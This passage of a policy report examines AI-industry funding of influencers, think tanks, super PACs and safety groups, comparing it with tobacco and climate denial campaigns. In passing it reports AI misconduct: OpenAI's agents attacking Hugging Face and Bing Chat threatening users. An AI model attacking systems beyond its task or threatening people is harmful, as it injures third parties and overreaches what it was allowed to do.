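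The clients are harder to identify. One post carried an advertisement label and named Build American AI. Other campaigns promoted articles by a senior adviser to Innovation Council Action, but this is weaker evidence of who the client was, because anyone could have paid to promote the articles. The attacks on OpenAI also suggest that there was more than one client, since Build American AI's parent organisation took $25 million from OpenAI's president and the group would have little reason to pay for them.

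The investigation found no conclusive evidence that Nvidia was behind the campaigns and could not show that either non-profit paid for all of them, according to TechRadar's *Influencers were paid to back Donald Trump's Nvidia AI chip export*. Cybernews' *80+ influencers paid to promote Nvidia sales in China* goes further, initially saying that the non-profits "paid them all", though it later acknowledges that no conclusive evidence connects Nvidia to the campaigns.

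An influencer named on a list of Urban Legend's creators replied that earning money from promotions does not mean somebody scripted his political opinions (theofficertatum, in *Conservative Influencers ACCUSED of Being PAID Propagandists*). Think tanks gave a similar answer about tobacco money. The influencer could be right about his opinions, but his followers still need to know about a payment to judge why they are seeing a particular article.

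Six days before the Urban Legend report, the Midas Project identified more than 400 apparently fake accounts that took Nvidia's side on export controls and insulted members of Congress who disagreed. According to Model Republic's *Hundreds of fake accounts defended Jensen Huang and attacked lawmakers*, the same network supported a militia in Sudan's civil war, so it probably worked for several clients. Nvidia said it had only recently become aware of the accounts and had failed to find their source.

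### Four kinds of claim

Think tanks explain their positions at greater length than influencers do, so their arguments are easier to assess. Several that write about AI have publicly disclosed technology donors. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF) lists its corporate supporters, including Google and Microsoft. Google lists the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, among the groups it supports. Chamber of Progress, which is a trade association under this report's definition, names its corporate partners. These groups' arguments against AI rules fall into four kinds.

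The first argument is that the risk is unreal or greatly exaggerated. Patrick Grady and Daniel Castro made a version of it in *Tech Panics, Generative AI, and the Need for Regulatory Caution* (2023), for ITIF's Center for Data Innovation. They described a cycle in which fears about a new technology rise, peak and fade as people get used to it, and argued that alarm about AI was following the same course. History offers many such panics, but it also includes asbestos, leaded petrol and cigarettes, where the people who raised the alarm were right. The cycle can explain why some people fear AI, but it can't show whether AI is dangerous.

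Grady and Castro's 2023 paper also makes the second kind of claim, that the evidence is still too weak to justify regulation. This claim comes closest to the tobacco strategy, and it is the one that new events can most easily make out of date. Three years later, OpenAI's own agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face, which made it much harder to call such risks speculative. Anyone repeating the argument now should have to say what evidence would be enough.

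The third claim is that a rule would cost too much. Chamber of Progress made this claim in 2024 against SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety measures from developers of the largest AI models. American Edge made a version of it in its warnings about small businesses. A developer can fairly object to an expensive rule that does little good. The claim is most useful when it comes with an estimate of the expense and a comparison with the harm the rule might prevent, because without those it could be made against any regulation.

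The fourth is that China will win. In an R Street paper, *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues around AI and Robotics* (2023), Adam Thierer argued that rivals such as China would not respect a global pause or regulator, and that sweeping controls could create dangers of their own. He mostly disputed the remedies, not the existence of the risk. His argument about China counts against a domestic safety rule only if the rule would slow American companies enough for Chinese ones to benefit. A requirement to test a model before release might delay it by weeks, while a ban on building data centres could have a much larger effect.

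The argument about China has also been used to support quite different policies. American Edge used it to oppose regulation in the United States. In the posts on chip exports, influencers used it to defend selling advanced hardware to China, on the theory that Chinese companies would otherwise build their own. Both positions could be correct, but the same argument can also be used to support restricting China, so it needs more detail before it can justify any of these policies.

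### The Bitcoin Policy Institute's report on foreign influence

The Bitcoin Policy Institute's *Foreign Influence in the Campaign against American AI* (2026) extends the argument about China by attributing opposition to AI to foreign influence. Its author, Sam Lyman, was previously public policy director at Riot Platforms, a cryptocurrency and AI infrastructure company. The institute campaigns for more American computing infrastructure. Lyman accepts that people have legitimate worries about how much water and electricity data centres use, but he argues that Chinese and Russian state media, a network of left-wing non-profits and foreign billionaires have helped to drive the campaign against the centres.

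He is right that Chinese state outlets published items blaming American data centres for rising electricity prices. But they did so under their own names, and he offers no evidence that the items changed anyone's mind.

The non-profits receive money from Neville Roy Singham, an American businessman in Shanghai whom the *New York Times* linked to Chinese propaganda in 2023. Lyman writes that payments to a related network in India were "judicially identified" as coming from the Chinese government, but he cites a police chargesheet, which is an accusation rather than a court's finding. Much of the AI material he quotes from Singham's network opposes American controls on chip exports. Nvidia has also fought such controls, so agreeing with Beijing about them is poor evidence of working for it.

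Lyman's total for the billionaires is more than $2 billion in foreign-linked grants to American advocacy groups, but that money supported many causes. His most direct example is a 2024 grant of $1,255,000 from the foundation of Hansjörg Wyss, a Swiss billionaire, to the education arm of Americans for Financial Reform. In December 2025, Americans for Financial Reform and more than 230 other organisations signed a letter calling for a halt to new data centres. Senator Bernie Sanders's side introduced a bill with similar demands 107 days later. Lyman treats this as a sign of coordination, but campaigners write such letters because they want someone to introduce a bill. He also does not show that the grant had anything to do with data centres.

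Lyman's introduction describes a Senate event on AI as "the culmination of an influence campaign", but near the end he leaves it to investigators to establish whether the three groups formally coordinate.

NPR looked for independent evidence of Chinese efforts against data centres and found little. In Michigan Public's *The theory taking the rich by storm*, Darren Linvill, who studies foreign influence campaigns at Clemson University, said, "We haven't found much". He thought Chinese state media were far more interested in promoting China's own data centres. Several groups that Lyman named denied any Chinese funding or involvement.

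OpenAI banned a cluster of accounts that had used ChatGPT to write posts against data centres while posing as Americans. A Chinese company probably ran the accounts for provincial governments. The posts attracted little attention, and OpenAI concluded that they had joined an existing debate. This conclusion is more believable because OpenAI needs data centres and would have gained from blaming China for the opposition to them.

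Local opposition to data centres can be explained without foreign funding. In a Gallup poll that NPR cites, 71 per cent of Americans opposed building data centres in their area. Kevin O'Leary, an investor in a huge data centre planned in Utah, claimed there was evidence that the Chinese Communist Party was sending millions of dollars to his opponents. NPR checked the tax records of one group he accused, Alliance for a Better Utah, and found that its annual income was about $200,000, much the same as over the past decade.

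Lyman's report therefore contains some accurate information about Chinese media and foreign donors but does not support its main claim.

### Sceptics without known industry funding

Some researchers doubt the largest claims about AI and are not known to have been paid by the industry to do so. In *AI Existential Risk Probabilities Are Too Unreliable to Inform Policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that nobody has a sound method for estimating the chance that AI will cause human extinction. There are no past cases to count and no accepted theory to calculate from, so the published figures are largely personal opinion. This is a claim that the evidence is insufficient, but it is precise enough for other researchers to answer by producing a better method.

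In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would change society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations adopt new technology slowly. They favoured making society more resilient over restricting who may build powerful systems. AI companies would welcome parts of that conclusion, and a lobbyist could quote it accurately. Doing so would politicise their intellectual scepticism without changing why they wrote the paper.

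The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna are more dismissive of AI's abilities. In *The AI Con* (2025), they treat predictions of utopia and extinction as hype that serves the companies. But they also want stronger protection for workers, artists and people harmed by automated decisions. Leading the Future would welcome their views on extinction but not on regulation.

Even these sceptics have worked in the industry, Kapoor at Facebook and Hanna at Google. Both would count as having industry ties under the broad definition that Abdalla and Abdalla used for computer science professors. Hanna is now one of the industry's fiercest critics, so a past industry job is a poor predictor of someone's conclusions.

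## Are the warnings about AI also paid for?

Many groups that warn about AI depend on a few wealthy donors, some of whom have invested in AI companies. Much of this funding is publicly disclosed, but one of the main campaign groups has also passed anonymous money to super PACs. Critics separately accuse AI companies of talking about distant catastrophe because it makes their products seem impressive and draws attention away from present harms. Companies can gain from such talk, but the idea that AI could cause a catastrophe is older than the companies, and the critics rely more on timing and motive than on internal documents.

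### Coefficient Giving

Coefficient Giving, a grant-making organisation known as Open Philanthropy until late 2025, has been the largest charitable funder of AI safety work. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. It funds university research, policy organisations and, through the Tarbell Center, journalism about AI. Heavy reliance on one funder is a weakness even if the funder is honest, because researchers know which questions it prefers. Abdalla and Abdalla made the same argument about technology companies' grants to universities.

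The organisation also has close ties to AI companies. In 2017 it gave $30 million to OpenAI, then a non-profit, and disclosed that its director, Holden Karnofsky, was engaged to the sister of Dario Amodei, an OpenAI researcher. Amodei and his sister later co-founded Anthropic. Moskovitz invested in Anthropic in 2021, as did Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and another large donor to AI safety.

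These investments are a conflict of interest, but they don't explain where the concern came from. Open Philanthropy had made AI risk a priority by 2016, five years before Anthropic was founded. It also tends to fund people who already share its concern, which probably explains much of its agreement with its grantees.

Semafor's *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* cites a 2023 Politico report that Open Philanthropy "effectively created" the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which places AI specialists in government offices. Semafor also reports that allies of "accelerationists", who want faster AI development, worked to draw the media's attention to this kind of influence. These allies had their own reasons for doing so, but officials should still know who pays their advisers.

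ControlAI, a campaign group based in London, wants governments to prohibit superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Its staff brief legislators and draft legislation for them, as lobbyists of all kinds do. A legislator who receives a draft from ControlAI knows what the group wants, but voters will know who wrote the text only if the legislator tells them. A ban would stop AI companies from building what several of them are aiming for, so someone trying to protect an investment in those companies would have little reason to support it.

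### Anthropic and Public First Action

On 12 February 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced a $20 million gift to Public First Action, a 501(c)(4) group that campaigns for AI safeguards. The company wanted transparency rules for the most powerful models, controls on chip exports and targeted regulation of biological and cyber risks. It also opposed overriding state laws unless Congress passed stronger ones.

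When Anthropic (2026) gave a second $20 million on 21 July, it stated that neither donation could be used to influence the election of any candidate for federal, state or local office. Its announcement of the first donation had not mentioned this condition, and Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) gave the impression that the money would go to election campaigns.

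The condition matters less than it seems to, because if Anthropic's money pays for staff and public education, the group can spend more of its other income on elections. The condition also did not apply to Anthropic's employees. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, gave $1 million to the Public First network. Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (making AI systems behave as intended), and another Anthropic researcher also gave to the network's super PACs.

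Anthropic is not the group's only large source of money. According to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026), the group had raised more than $80 million by 30 June, when Anthropic had given only its first $20 million. With the July gift, Anthropic's share would be at most about 40 per cent.

A bigger problem is that the other donors are unnamed. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* found that Public First Action had passed at least $5.5 million to its three affiliated super PACs. Anthropic was the non-profit's only publicly known donor, and its gift could not be used for this, so Transformer concluded that the money came from unnamed donors. That reasoning is sound if the group kept to Anthropic's condition. Public First Action, which lists "Accountability and Transparency" as its top AI policy issue,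 declined to discuss its donors.

Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher who openly gave $500,000 to the network, told Transformer that the arrangement "seems pretty standard". He is right that it is common. The Nation's *"Gray Money" Is Fueling a Bipartisan Arms Race for Control of Congress* (2026) counts at least $642 million that non-profits with undisclosed donors gave to PACs this election cycle, through late August. Public First Action's $5.5 million is less than 1 per cent of that. But voters still could not find out who was paying, whereas Public First Action's main opponent, Leading the Future, named its donors. Transformer's criticism is more credible because Transformer has funding from supporters of AI safety.

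Anthropic could gain from some of the policies it is paying to promote. Export controls would hold back Chinese competitors, as would the curbs it wants on "distillation" (training a model on a rival's outputs to copy its abilities). A rich company can also afford safety tests more easily than a poor one. But the transparency rules Anthropic wants would apply only to developers of the most powerful models, so they would cover Anthropic and its largest rivals but not small firms. In July it also called for independent evaluations, civil penalties and a way for governments to block dangerous models, all of which could cost Anthropic a great deal.

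Campaign Legal Center is right to count Anthropic's gifts in its total for industry spending, because the company has so much at stake. But Anthropic announced its gifts, unlike the unnamed donors to the same group.

### The UN's scientific panel

The United Nations General Assembly set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Secretary-General António Guterres promised that it would provide "rigorous, independent scientific insight", according to Euronews (2026). *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest* (Ahmed, 2026), published in Byline Times on 25 September, reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts" of interest.

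At least one such connection was already public. The United Nations' *Panel Members* lists the panel's co-chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, as co-president of LawZero, a non-profit that works on safer AI. When LawZero launched in June 2025, its backers included Open Philanthropy and Tallinn. Bengio should declare such funding, but he had been warning publicly about AI since 2023, so it did not create his opinion. Other members have more direct ties to industry. SITA's *Maria Ressaová a Yoshua Bengio boli nominovaní do panelu OSN* names nominees from Google DeepMind and Microsoft, and quotes Guterres as saying all members would serve in a personal capacity.

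The panel's documents do not settle the question. *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) examined the panel's first report in July, before the Byline Times investigation. The panel had named its funders as the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund built on technology wealth. It had not published the amounts, any conditions or its members' declarations of interest. Tucker and colleagues stressed that this was "not evidence of capture". Dignum disclosed that she had sat on the advisory body that recommended creating the panel.

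Part of the problem dates from the creation of the UN's AI panel. Governments could not agree on detailed principles for it, and the founding document set out no process for making its rules of procedure, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. The IPCC, the UN's climate panel, has rules of procedure that cover conflicts of interest. It keeps experts' declarations of interests confidential and has a committee review them, while the European Medicines Agency publishes each expert's declaration.

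It is hard to see the donors' interests in what the panel wrote. Tucker and colleagues complain that it put catastrophic risk ahead of harms from existing systems, but they link this emphasis to prominent members' research interests. McNeil (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN’s Vision Entrenches It*, notes that the panel criticised the concentration of AI in "a handful of firms", which investors in those firms would be unlikely to have requested, but also that it promoted the rapid spread of AI worldwide, which would suit those investors.

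### OpenAI's subpoenas

In 2025 OpenAI subpoenaed documents from several small groups to find out who was funding them. The groups, including Encode and the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity (CANI), had opposed its plan to become a more conventional for-profit business. OpenAI sent the subpoenas while defending a lawsuit by Elon Musk, who had co-founded the company and now owned a competitor.

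The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions* quotes OpenAI's lawyer, Ann O'Leary, as saying the aim was "transparency in terms of who funded these organizations". OpenAI wanted to know whether the groups' backers held shares in its competitors, and O'Leary accused the groups of avoiding the question. She later signed the election form for OpenAI's child-safety coalition in California, which also had problems with disclosure.

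The groups denied any ties to Musk or Meta. Encode's founder, Sneha Revanur, said her organisation respected OpenAI and wanted powerful technology developed transparently. Her colleague Nathan Calvin thought the company had "a hard time believing" that people might simply care about the issue. OpenAI was plainly mistaken about one possible link to Musk, which it suspected because CANI's chair lived in a house owned by a company called Tesla Place, LLC. The couple who owned the house explained that the street used to be called Tesla Street.

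OpenAI could fairly ask who funded Encode, because a competitor secretly paying for a campaign against the company would be politicised scepticism or something close to it. Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's attempt to stop the restructuring, but agreeing with Musk in court is not evidence of taking his money. Calvin later wrote that the subpoena also asked for his communications about SB 53, a California AI safety bill that Encode supported. OpenAI did not need those to find out who funded Encode, and answering a broad legal demand is expensive for a small group.

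### Do companies gain by predicting catastrophe?

The second accusation is that AI companies exaggerate future harm, whereas cigarette companies cast doubt on present harm. *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026), an article for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, makes this accusation. It argues that the exaggeration leads politicians to neglect discrimination and deepfakes, and to believe that only the companies can control what they have built.

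Kayser-Bril's evidence is mainly about timing. In March 2023, while the European Union was negotiating its AI Act, Musk and others called for a moratorium on new language models, but none of the executives who signed the call observed one. By September the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, was repeating the words of a statement on extinction that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had signed in May. She then praised the "voluntary rules" that American companies had designed. Official papers on AI from 2016 and 2021 had not listed the collapse of society among the risks.

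The release of ChatGPT in late 2022 could also explain this sequence, since officials who had used it had reason to think about more powerful systems. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic did not sign the March letter, and many academics signed the May statement. Kayser-Bril himself thinks executives probably saw the power of the narrative and "pushed ahead", without any secret agreement. He cites no internal document showing that they did this.

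O'Sullivan argues in *The Politics Of Superintelligence* that investors may forgive a company's losses and accept an enormous valuation if they believe it is building humanity's last invention. The company can also present itself as the only responsible builder of a technology that somebody will build anyway. He points to OpenAI's board, which tried to dismiss Sam Altman in November 2023 and failed after Microsoft and most of the staff supported him. This shows that investors could defeat the people charged with restraining the company, but it doesn't show that the warnings were insincere.

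Some warnings also work as advertisements. When Anthropic announced its July donation, it wrote that its Claude Mythos Preview model had found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system. This is a reason to regulate such models, and it would also impress potential customers, but that doesn't make the claim false.

Frightening people also has drawbacks for AI companies. Sledge found that only 5 per cent of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races by late October. Rick Claypool of the watchdog Public Citizen told him that the companies had underestimated public hostility to data centres and to systems that their makers say might "kill us all". Governments may also believe the warnings. Tucker and colleagues describe a US directive in June 2026 that made Anthropic disable two of its models worldwide for 18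 days, though they do not attribute the directive to the company's warnings.

People who sincerely warn about AI can help the industry without meaning to. Religion News Service quotes the writer Adam Becker, who argues that those who predict destruction by superintelligence "serve the same interests" as those who promise that it will solve everything. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* similarly argues that the people most vocal about existential risk have done as much as anyone to speed up the industry. The early funding of OpenAI and Anthropic supports this. But Baum's definition depends on the speaker's purpose, so a sincere warning is not politicised just because a company finds it useful.

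### Safety tests as a reason to wait

*Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) makes a narrower argument about safety techniques, which is easier to check because it relies on companies' published statements. It uses "anti-regulatory AI" to mean protective technology that also helps a company avoid existing rules or influence future ones. For example, a company that trains a model on artificial data may protect people's privacy, and may also argue that privacy law does not apply because the data does not describe real people.

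Their most important example is the testing of AI models for dangerous abilities, which companies treat as good enough to support a voluntary promise but too immature to support a law. Companies promise to add safeguards if a model reaches a certain level in these tests, and they describe the tests as rigorous to make the promise credible. When legislators propose binding rules, however, companies describe the science of testing as "nascent". In his 2024 response to SB 1047, the California safety bill, Amodei called this "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early".

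Amodei's argument is close to the tobacco strategy, except that he accepted that the risk was real and objected more to detailed rules than to regulation in general. It had some merit, since a law that required a poor test could be hard to correct. Yew and Judge do not claim that the techniques protect no one, and a regulator would need good tests to enforce a binding law.

Both authors list an affiliation with the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, which Open Philanthropy helped start with a large grant in 2016. In this case at least, their connection to safety funding did not stop them from criticising Anthropic.

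### Earlier warnings and binding rules

The fear of superintelligence is older than today's AI companies, so they cannot have invented it as a sales pitch, though they could still use it as one. O'Sullivan traces the idea to the mathematicians John von Neumann, in the 1950s, and Irving John Good, in the 1960s. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025), a critique of recent predictions of extinction, also traces the argument to Good, in 1965. OpenAI was founded in 2015.

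Some people also gave up jobs in the industry before warning about it. Euronews reports that Mrinank Sharma, a former safety researcher at Anthropic, wrote that "the world is in peril" from AI and other crises. Former employees may still have a financial interest if they keep shares. However, a warning that led to strict regulation could reduce the value of those shares.

If companies used warnings of catastrophe mainly to influence policy, those warnings should feature prominently in their arguments against regulation. AI Accountability Lab's *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* recorded 249 signs of industry influence in 100 news articles. The justifications it highlights claim that regulation stifles innovation, dismiss rules as red tape, or appeal to the national interest. American Edge used much the same arguments. The study covers what journalists reported, so it could miss what executives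 tell officials in private.

How companies respond to binding rules reveals more than how often they mention extinction. AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* notes that much of the industry fought SB 1047, although the bill covered only a narrow class of advanced models. OpenAI, whose chief executive had signed the statement on extinction a year earlier, opposed it. Anthropic asked for changes, and after legislators amended the bill, it judged that the benefits probably outweighed the costs. Anthropic has since supported transparency laws in several states, but these constrain it less than a government power to block models would. It now says governments should have that power, and its response to a bill that included it would test that commitment.

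## How closely does the AI case resemble tobacco and climate?

AI companies and investors now fund the same types of organisation that tobacco and oil companies used, but these groups seldom argue that AI is safe. Experts disagree about AI's most serious risks far more than they did about smoking, and several leading AI companies warn of those risks themselves. There is also no AI equivalent of the tobacco industry's archive of internal documents. The AI case most closely resembles the later climate dispute, when industry increasingly argued about the cost of climate policy.

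### Baum's forecast

When Seth Baum looked for politicised scepticism about superintelligence in 2018, he found only hints of it, including sceptical remarks by executives such as Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg. Sceptics were not running advertising campaigns, and most did not attack the scholars they disagreed with. In a survey of 45 projects trying to build AI that could reason about many different subjects, only two dismissed the risks.

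Baum thought this could change, and the condition he stressed most was a threat to profits. Companies generally adopt the tobacco strategy only when regulation threatens their profits, and in 2018 nobody knew how profitable advanced AI would be. Salon's *If AI kills us, don't blame the machine* (2026) says that the leading AI companies still have no path to profitability. But Big Technology's *It’s Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic must grow quickly to justify their valuations before they sell shares to the public, and that a political pause could prevent that growth. Baum's condition therefore holds, although regulation threatens more the profits investors expect than any the companies make now.

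Baum also noted that technology companies could afford campaigns as large as those of the tobacco and oil industries. The technology industry's spending on the 2026 midterms shows that it is willing to pay, though not always for weaker rules. Baum did not find the kind of advertising campaign that Build American AI now runs.

Personal attacks have become more common too. In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) describes a wave of hostile posts about people who warn about AI, after a researcher's widely discussed resignation in September. He alleges that industry insiders and political groups did much of the promoting. Johnston, who works for the Midas Project, accepts that well-funded groups also spread the warnings. An insider who shares a hostile post may simply agree with it, so sharing is weaker evidence of an industry strategy than a record of payment would be.

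Other conditions have mattered less so far. Baum wondered whether founders who controlled their companies' voting shares would resist shareholder pressure to politicise the issue. Zuckerberg's control did not stop Facebook from funding the American Edge Project. Baum also worried that companies such as Facebook and Google could use their own services to shape opinion. There is little public evidence that they have done this to spread doubt about AI, and American Edge paid for its advertisements on Facebook. Companies already reach the public through ordinary news coverage. The AI Accountability Lab cites an analysis which found that 67 per cent of quotations in the *New York Times*' reporting on AI came from technology companies and 6 per cent from civil society.

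Baum's last two conditions were already present in 2018. Many computer scientists doubted that superintelligence was possible, and they would be persuasive because industry had not paid them to say so. The people who best understood the technology were also often building it, which Baum compared to asking the agronomists who grow tobacco to study whether it causes cancer. Industry still plays a large part in research. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were among the 20 organisations with the most papers accepted at NeurIPS, a major AI conference, in 2023, according to *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*.

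### The three cases side by side

Most of Baum's conditions for a campaign now exist, but the campaign itself differs from the earlier ones in several ways.

| | Tobacco | Climate | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| State of the science | Disputed in 1954, settled by 1964 | Human cause established from 1995, with costs and remedies still debated | Some present harms well documented, catastrophic risk disputed |
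| What companies said in public | No proof that smoking causes cancer | The science is uncertain, then indirect acknowledgement | Some warn of extinction, others play down the danger |
| Unity of the industry | High, with a joint research committee | Fairly high, through coalitions and trade associations | Low, with companies funding opposite sides |
| Proof of intent | Millions of internal documents and a court ruling | Internal papers and a draft campaign plan | Funding records, some emails and reporters' sources |
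| Type of funded body | Research committee, front groups, think tanks | Think tanks and trade associations | Super PACs, 501(c)(4)s, think tanks, trade associations |
| Main argument for delay | The science is unsettled | The science is unsettled, then action costs too much | Rules will slow innovation and help China |

The AI industry's lack of unity makes a campaign of denial harder to run. Tobacco companies issued the Frank Statement together, so smokers heard much the same message from most of the industry. Anthropic, by contrast, pays for campaigns in favour of rules that Leading the Future opposes. If someone claimed on the industry's behalf that advanced AI was harmless, they would have to explain why one of its largest companies disagreed.

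### The dispute over "evidence-based" policy

The tobacco strategy's argument that the evidence is too weak for regulation has a serious academic version in AI policy. In September 2024, during the dispute over California's safety bill SB 1047, 17 scholars published a short statement, *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2024). They wrote that evidence of the risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard" before policymakers adopt "highly committal" policies. They wanted researchers to measure "marginal risk", the danger that AI adds to that of existing tools such as search engines.

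Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell responded in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*. They agree that policy needs evidence, but argue that too high a standard makes the evidence harder to get, because companies hold much of it. In 2023, for example, Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users. Microsoft worked on the faults but never published a report on their causes. A good record can also mislead people about a new kind of disaster, as with the space shuttle Challenger, which had flown nine times before it exploded.

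Casper and colleagues divide regulation into two types. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with their systems, like a ban on a food ingredient. Process regulation governs how developers work and what they must report, like a rule requiring nutrition labels. Ignorance about a risk can justify delaying a ban, but it is a reason to introduce reporting rules sooner, since these would produce the missing information. Casper and colleagues propose 15 process rules, including registration of the most advanced models, independent risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers.

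One comparison of the three cases presents three quotations and asks readers to guess who said them, to show how little the argument for delay has changed. One comes from a cancer doctor who told Congress in 1965 that it should act on tobacco only with "reasonably positive evidence". Another comes from a 1990 paper on climate by Fred Singer, and the third from members of Congress who opposed SB 1047. The quotations sound alike, but this does not show that the legislators were wrong, because a call for more evidence has to be judged against the evidence that already exists. The doctor's request was unreasonable because the Surgeon General had published his report on smoking the year before. Singer was writing five years before the IPCC found a human influence on the climate, when some doubt was still fair.

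Who has to provide the proof also matters. Casper and colleagues quote S.J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco who turned against its campaign: "A demand for scientific proof is always a formula for inaction and delay". This isn't always true. Drug regulators demand proof from the company, so a lack of evidence keeps the drug off the market. Tobacco companies wanted the proof to come from the people who proposed to regulate them.

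### Undisclosed affiliations

Casper and colleagues also accuse five of the statement's 17 authors of not disclosing industry ties. The statement listed only their universities and research institutes, but Joelle Pineau was Meta's vice president of AI research, and Fei-Fei Li, Percy Liang, Ion Stoica and Gaël Varoquaux had co-founded technology companies that AI regulation might affect. In October 2024 the authors added a note saying that several of them had unlisted affiliations, without naming any.

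This criticism is fair. The statement discussed a contested bill, and legislators would have wanted to know that one of the statement's authors worked for Meta. The omission does not show that anyone signed the statement to help a company. Twelve of the 17 authors were not among the five, and Casper and colleagues thank two of the 17, Rishi Bommasani and Dawn Song, for discussing the subject with them. Casper and colleagues also warn against treating everyone who calls for evidence-based policy as a single group.

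That group includes people with different interests. Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, likewise argued that governments should wait until they understood AI's marginal risks. His firm later funded Leading the Future. Anyone who knew where he worked could take the firm's interest into account, but the statement's readers saw only academic affiliations.

The scholars' best defence is that they asked governments for measures that a company trying to keep regulators ignorant would be unlikely to request. Bommasani and colleagues supported transparency requirements for advanced models and suggested that a public register of these models might help. They expected much more dangerous models soon and wanted a system to give early warning of them.

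Many of the same scholars went further in a July 2025 article in *Science*, which Stanford HAI's *Top scholars call for evidence based approach to AI policy* summarises. They acknowledged that the tobacco industry had used inconclusive studies to hold back policy. They recommended that governments legally protect outside researchers who test AI models and require large AI companies to disclose more about their safety practices. This time they listed company positions, including Li's at World Labs and Stoica's at Databricks. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) likewise counts forecasts, simulations and the history of other technologies as evidence, alongside observed harms.

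The two sides are now close on transparency but still differ on how much governments must know before they act. Several laws decide whether a rule applies to a model by the computing power used to develop it. Bommasani and colleagues objected that no solid evidence supported the chosen thresholds and asked for more rigorous studies. Casper and colleagues accept that computing power is a poor measure of danger, but they argue that if a rule only requires registration, the worst result is that some companies do unnecessary paperwork. This argument is weaker for independent risk assessments, which cost more. They reply that the leading developers have already promised to carry out risk assessments, though smaller companies may not have.

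### Counting influence in the news

The AI Accountability Lab's study of 100 news articles was part of a wider attempt to map how the AI industry influences regulation. Abeba Birhane and colleagues, at the lab in Dublin and other institutions, listed 27 mechanisms in five categories, including lobbying, funding research, hiring former officials and disregarding existing laws. They looked for reports of these mechanisms in the articles, 25 of which they chose at random from a set they had collected themselves. The other 75 came from Reuters' coverage of AI regulation around three international summits and the negotiations on the EU's AI Act. Two people read each article separately and settled their differences by discussion.

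Of the 100 articles, 89 contained at least one of the mechanisms. The University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight* reports that AI companies use similar techniques to the tobacco, drug and oil industries. Part of that similarity comes from the method, because the researchers based their list of mechanisms on studies of those industries. They did not apply the list to an industry with a better reputation, so the results cannot show whether AI companies behave worse than most.

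The counts are also a poor guide to how often each form of influence occurs. Lobbying appeared in 40 per cent of the articles from the researchers' own collection but only 3 per cent of those from Reuters. The lower figure reflects how seldom Reuters mentioned lobbying in these articles, since lobbying is routine and rarely makes news. The articles were also hard to classify. Before discussing their answers, the two readers chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles and had none in common for 35. Birhane and colleagues state that they did not try to measure the extent of capture.

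Their study is more useful as a record of the arguments. They found at least one justification for the industry's influence in 49 of the articles. The most common were that regulation stifles innovation (16 articles) and that it is red tape (15). Playing down risks was only one of the 27 mechanisms, which fits the industry's preference for other arguments in its own campaigns.

### Experts disagree about AI

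The most serious objection to the analogy is that tobacco companies were disputing something that most experts came to accept, while experts on AI remain divided. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* cites a survey of 1,580 AI researchers. More than half saw at least a 10 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power, but a large minority put the chance lower. Narayanan and Kapoor consider personal forecasts of this kind too unreliable for policy, and Big Technology calls the risk "completely unquantifiable".

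Baum expected this disagreement to last. Simple laboratory experiments can demonstrate the basic physics of global warming, but there is no comparably simple theory of intelligence from which to predict what a future system will do.

By the late 1960s, someone could ignore every doctor who doubted the link between smoking and cancer and miss very little, but ignoring every sceptic of AI risk would mean dismissing many qualified people. Yann LeCun, for example, is not worried about extinction. He runs an AI company and so has an interest, but he also shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for his work on deep learning. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the award with him, disagree and have become prominent critics of the technology.

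Like Bender and Hanna, Salvaggio (2025) is a sceptic who wants more regulation. He argues in *The AI Safety Debate Needs AI Skeptics* that the evidence for approaching superintelligence is flimsy, and fears that talk of it makes people trust unreliable systems. He compares the problem to unsafe cars and wants safety reviews to cover companies' decisions about how to design and use AI, which would make those companies more accountable. *AI Risk Skepticism* treats most doubts about AI's dangers as mistakes, but declines to say whether any particular sceptic has a hidden motive.

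Disagreement about extinction is a weaker excuse for delaying action on other harms. The 2025 *Science* article listed scams, sexual images made without consent, bias and privacy violations among the harms that AI already causes. It listed hacking with AI among the risks supported by only partial evidence. A year later, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

### Companies that warn about their own products

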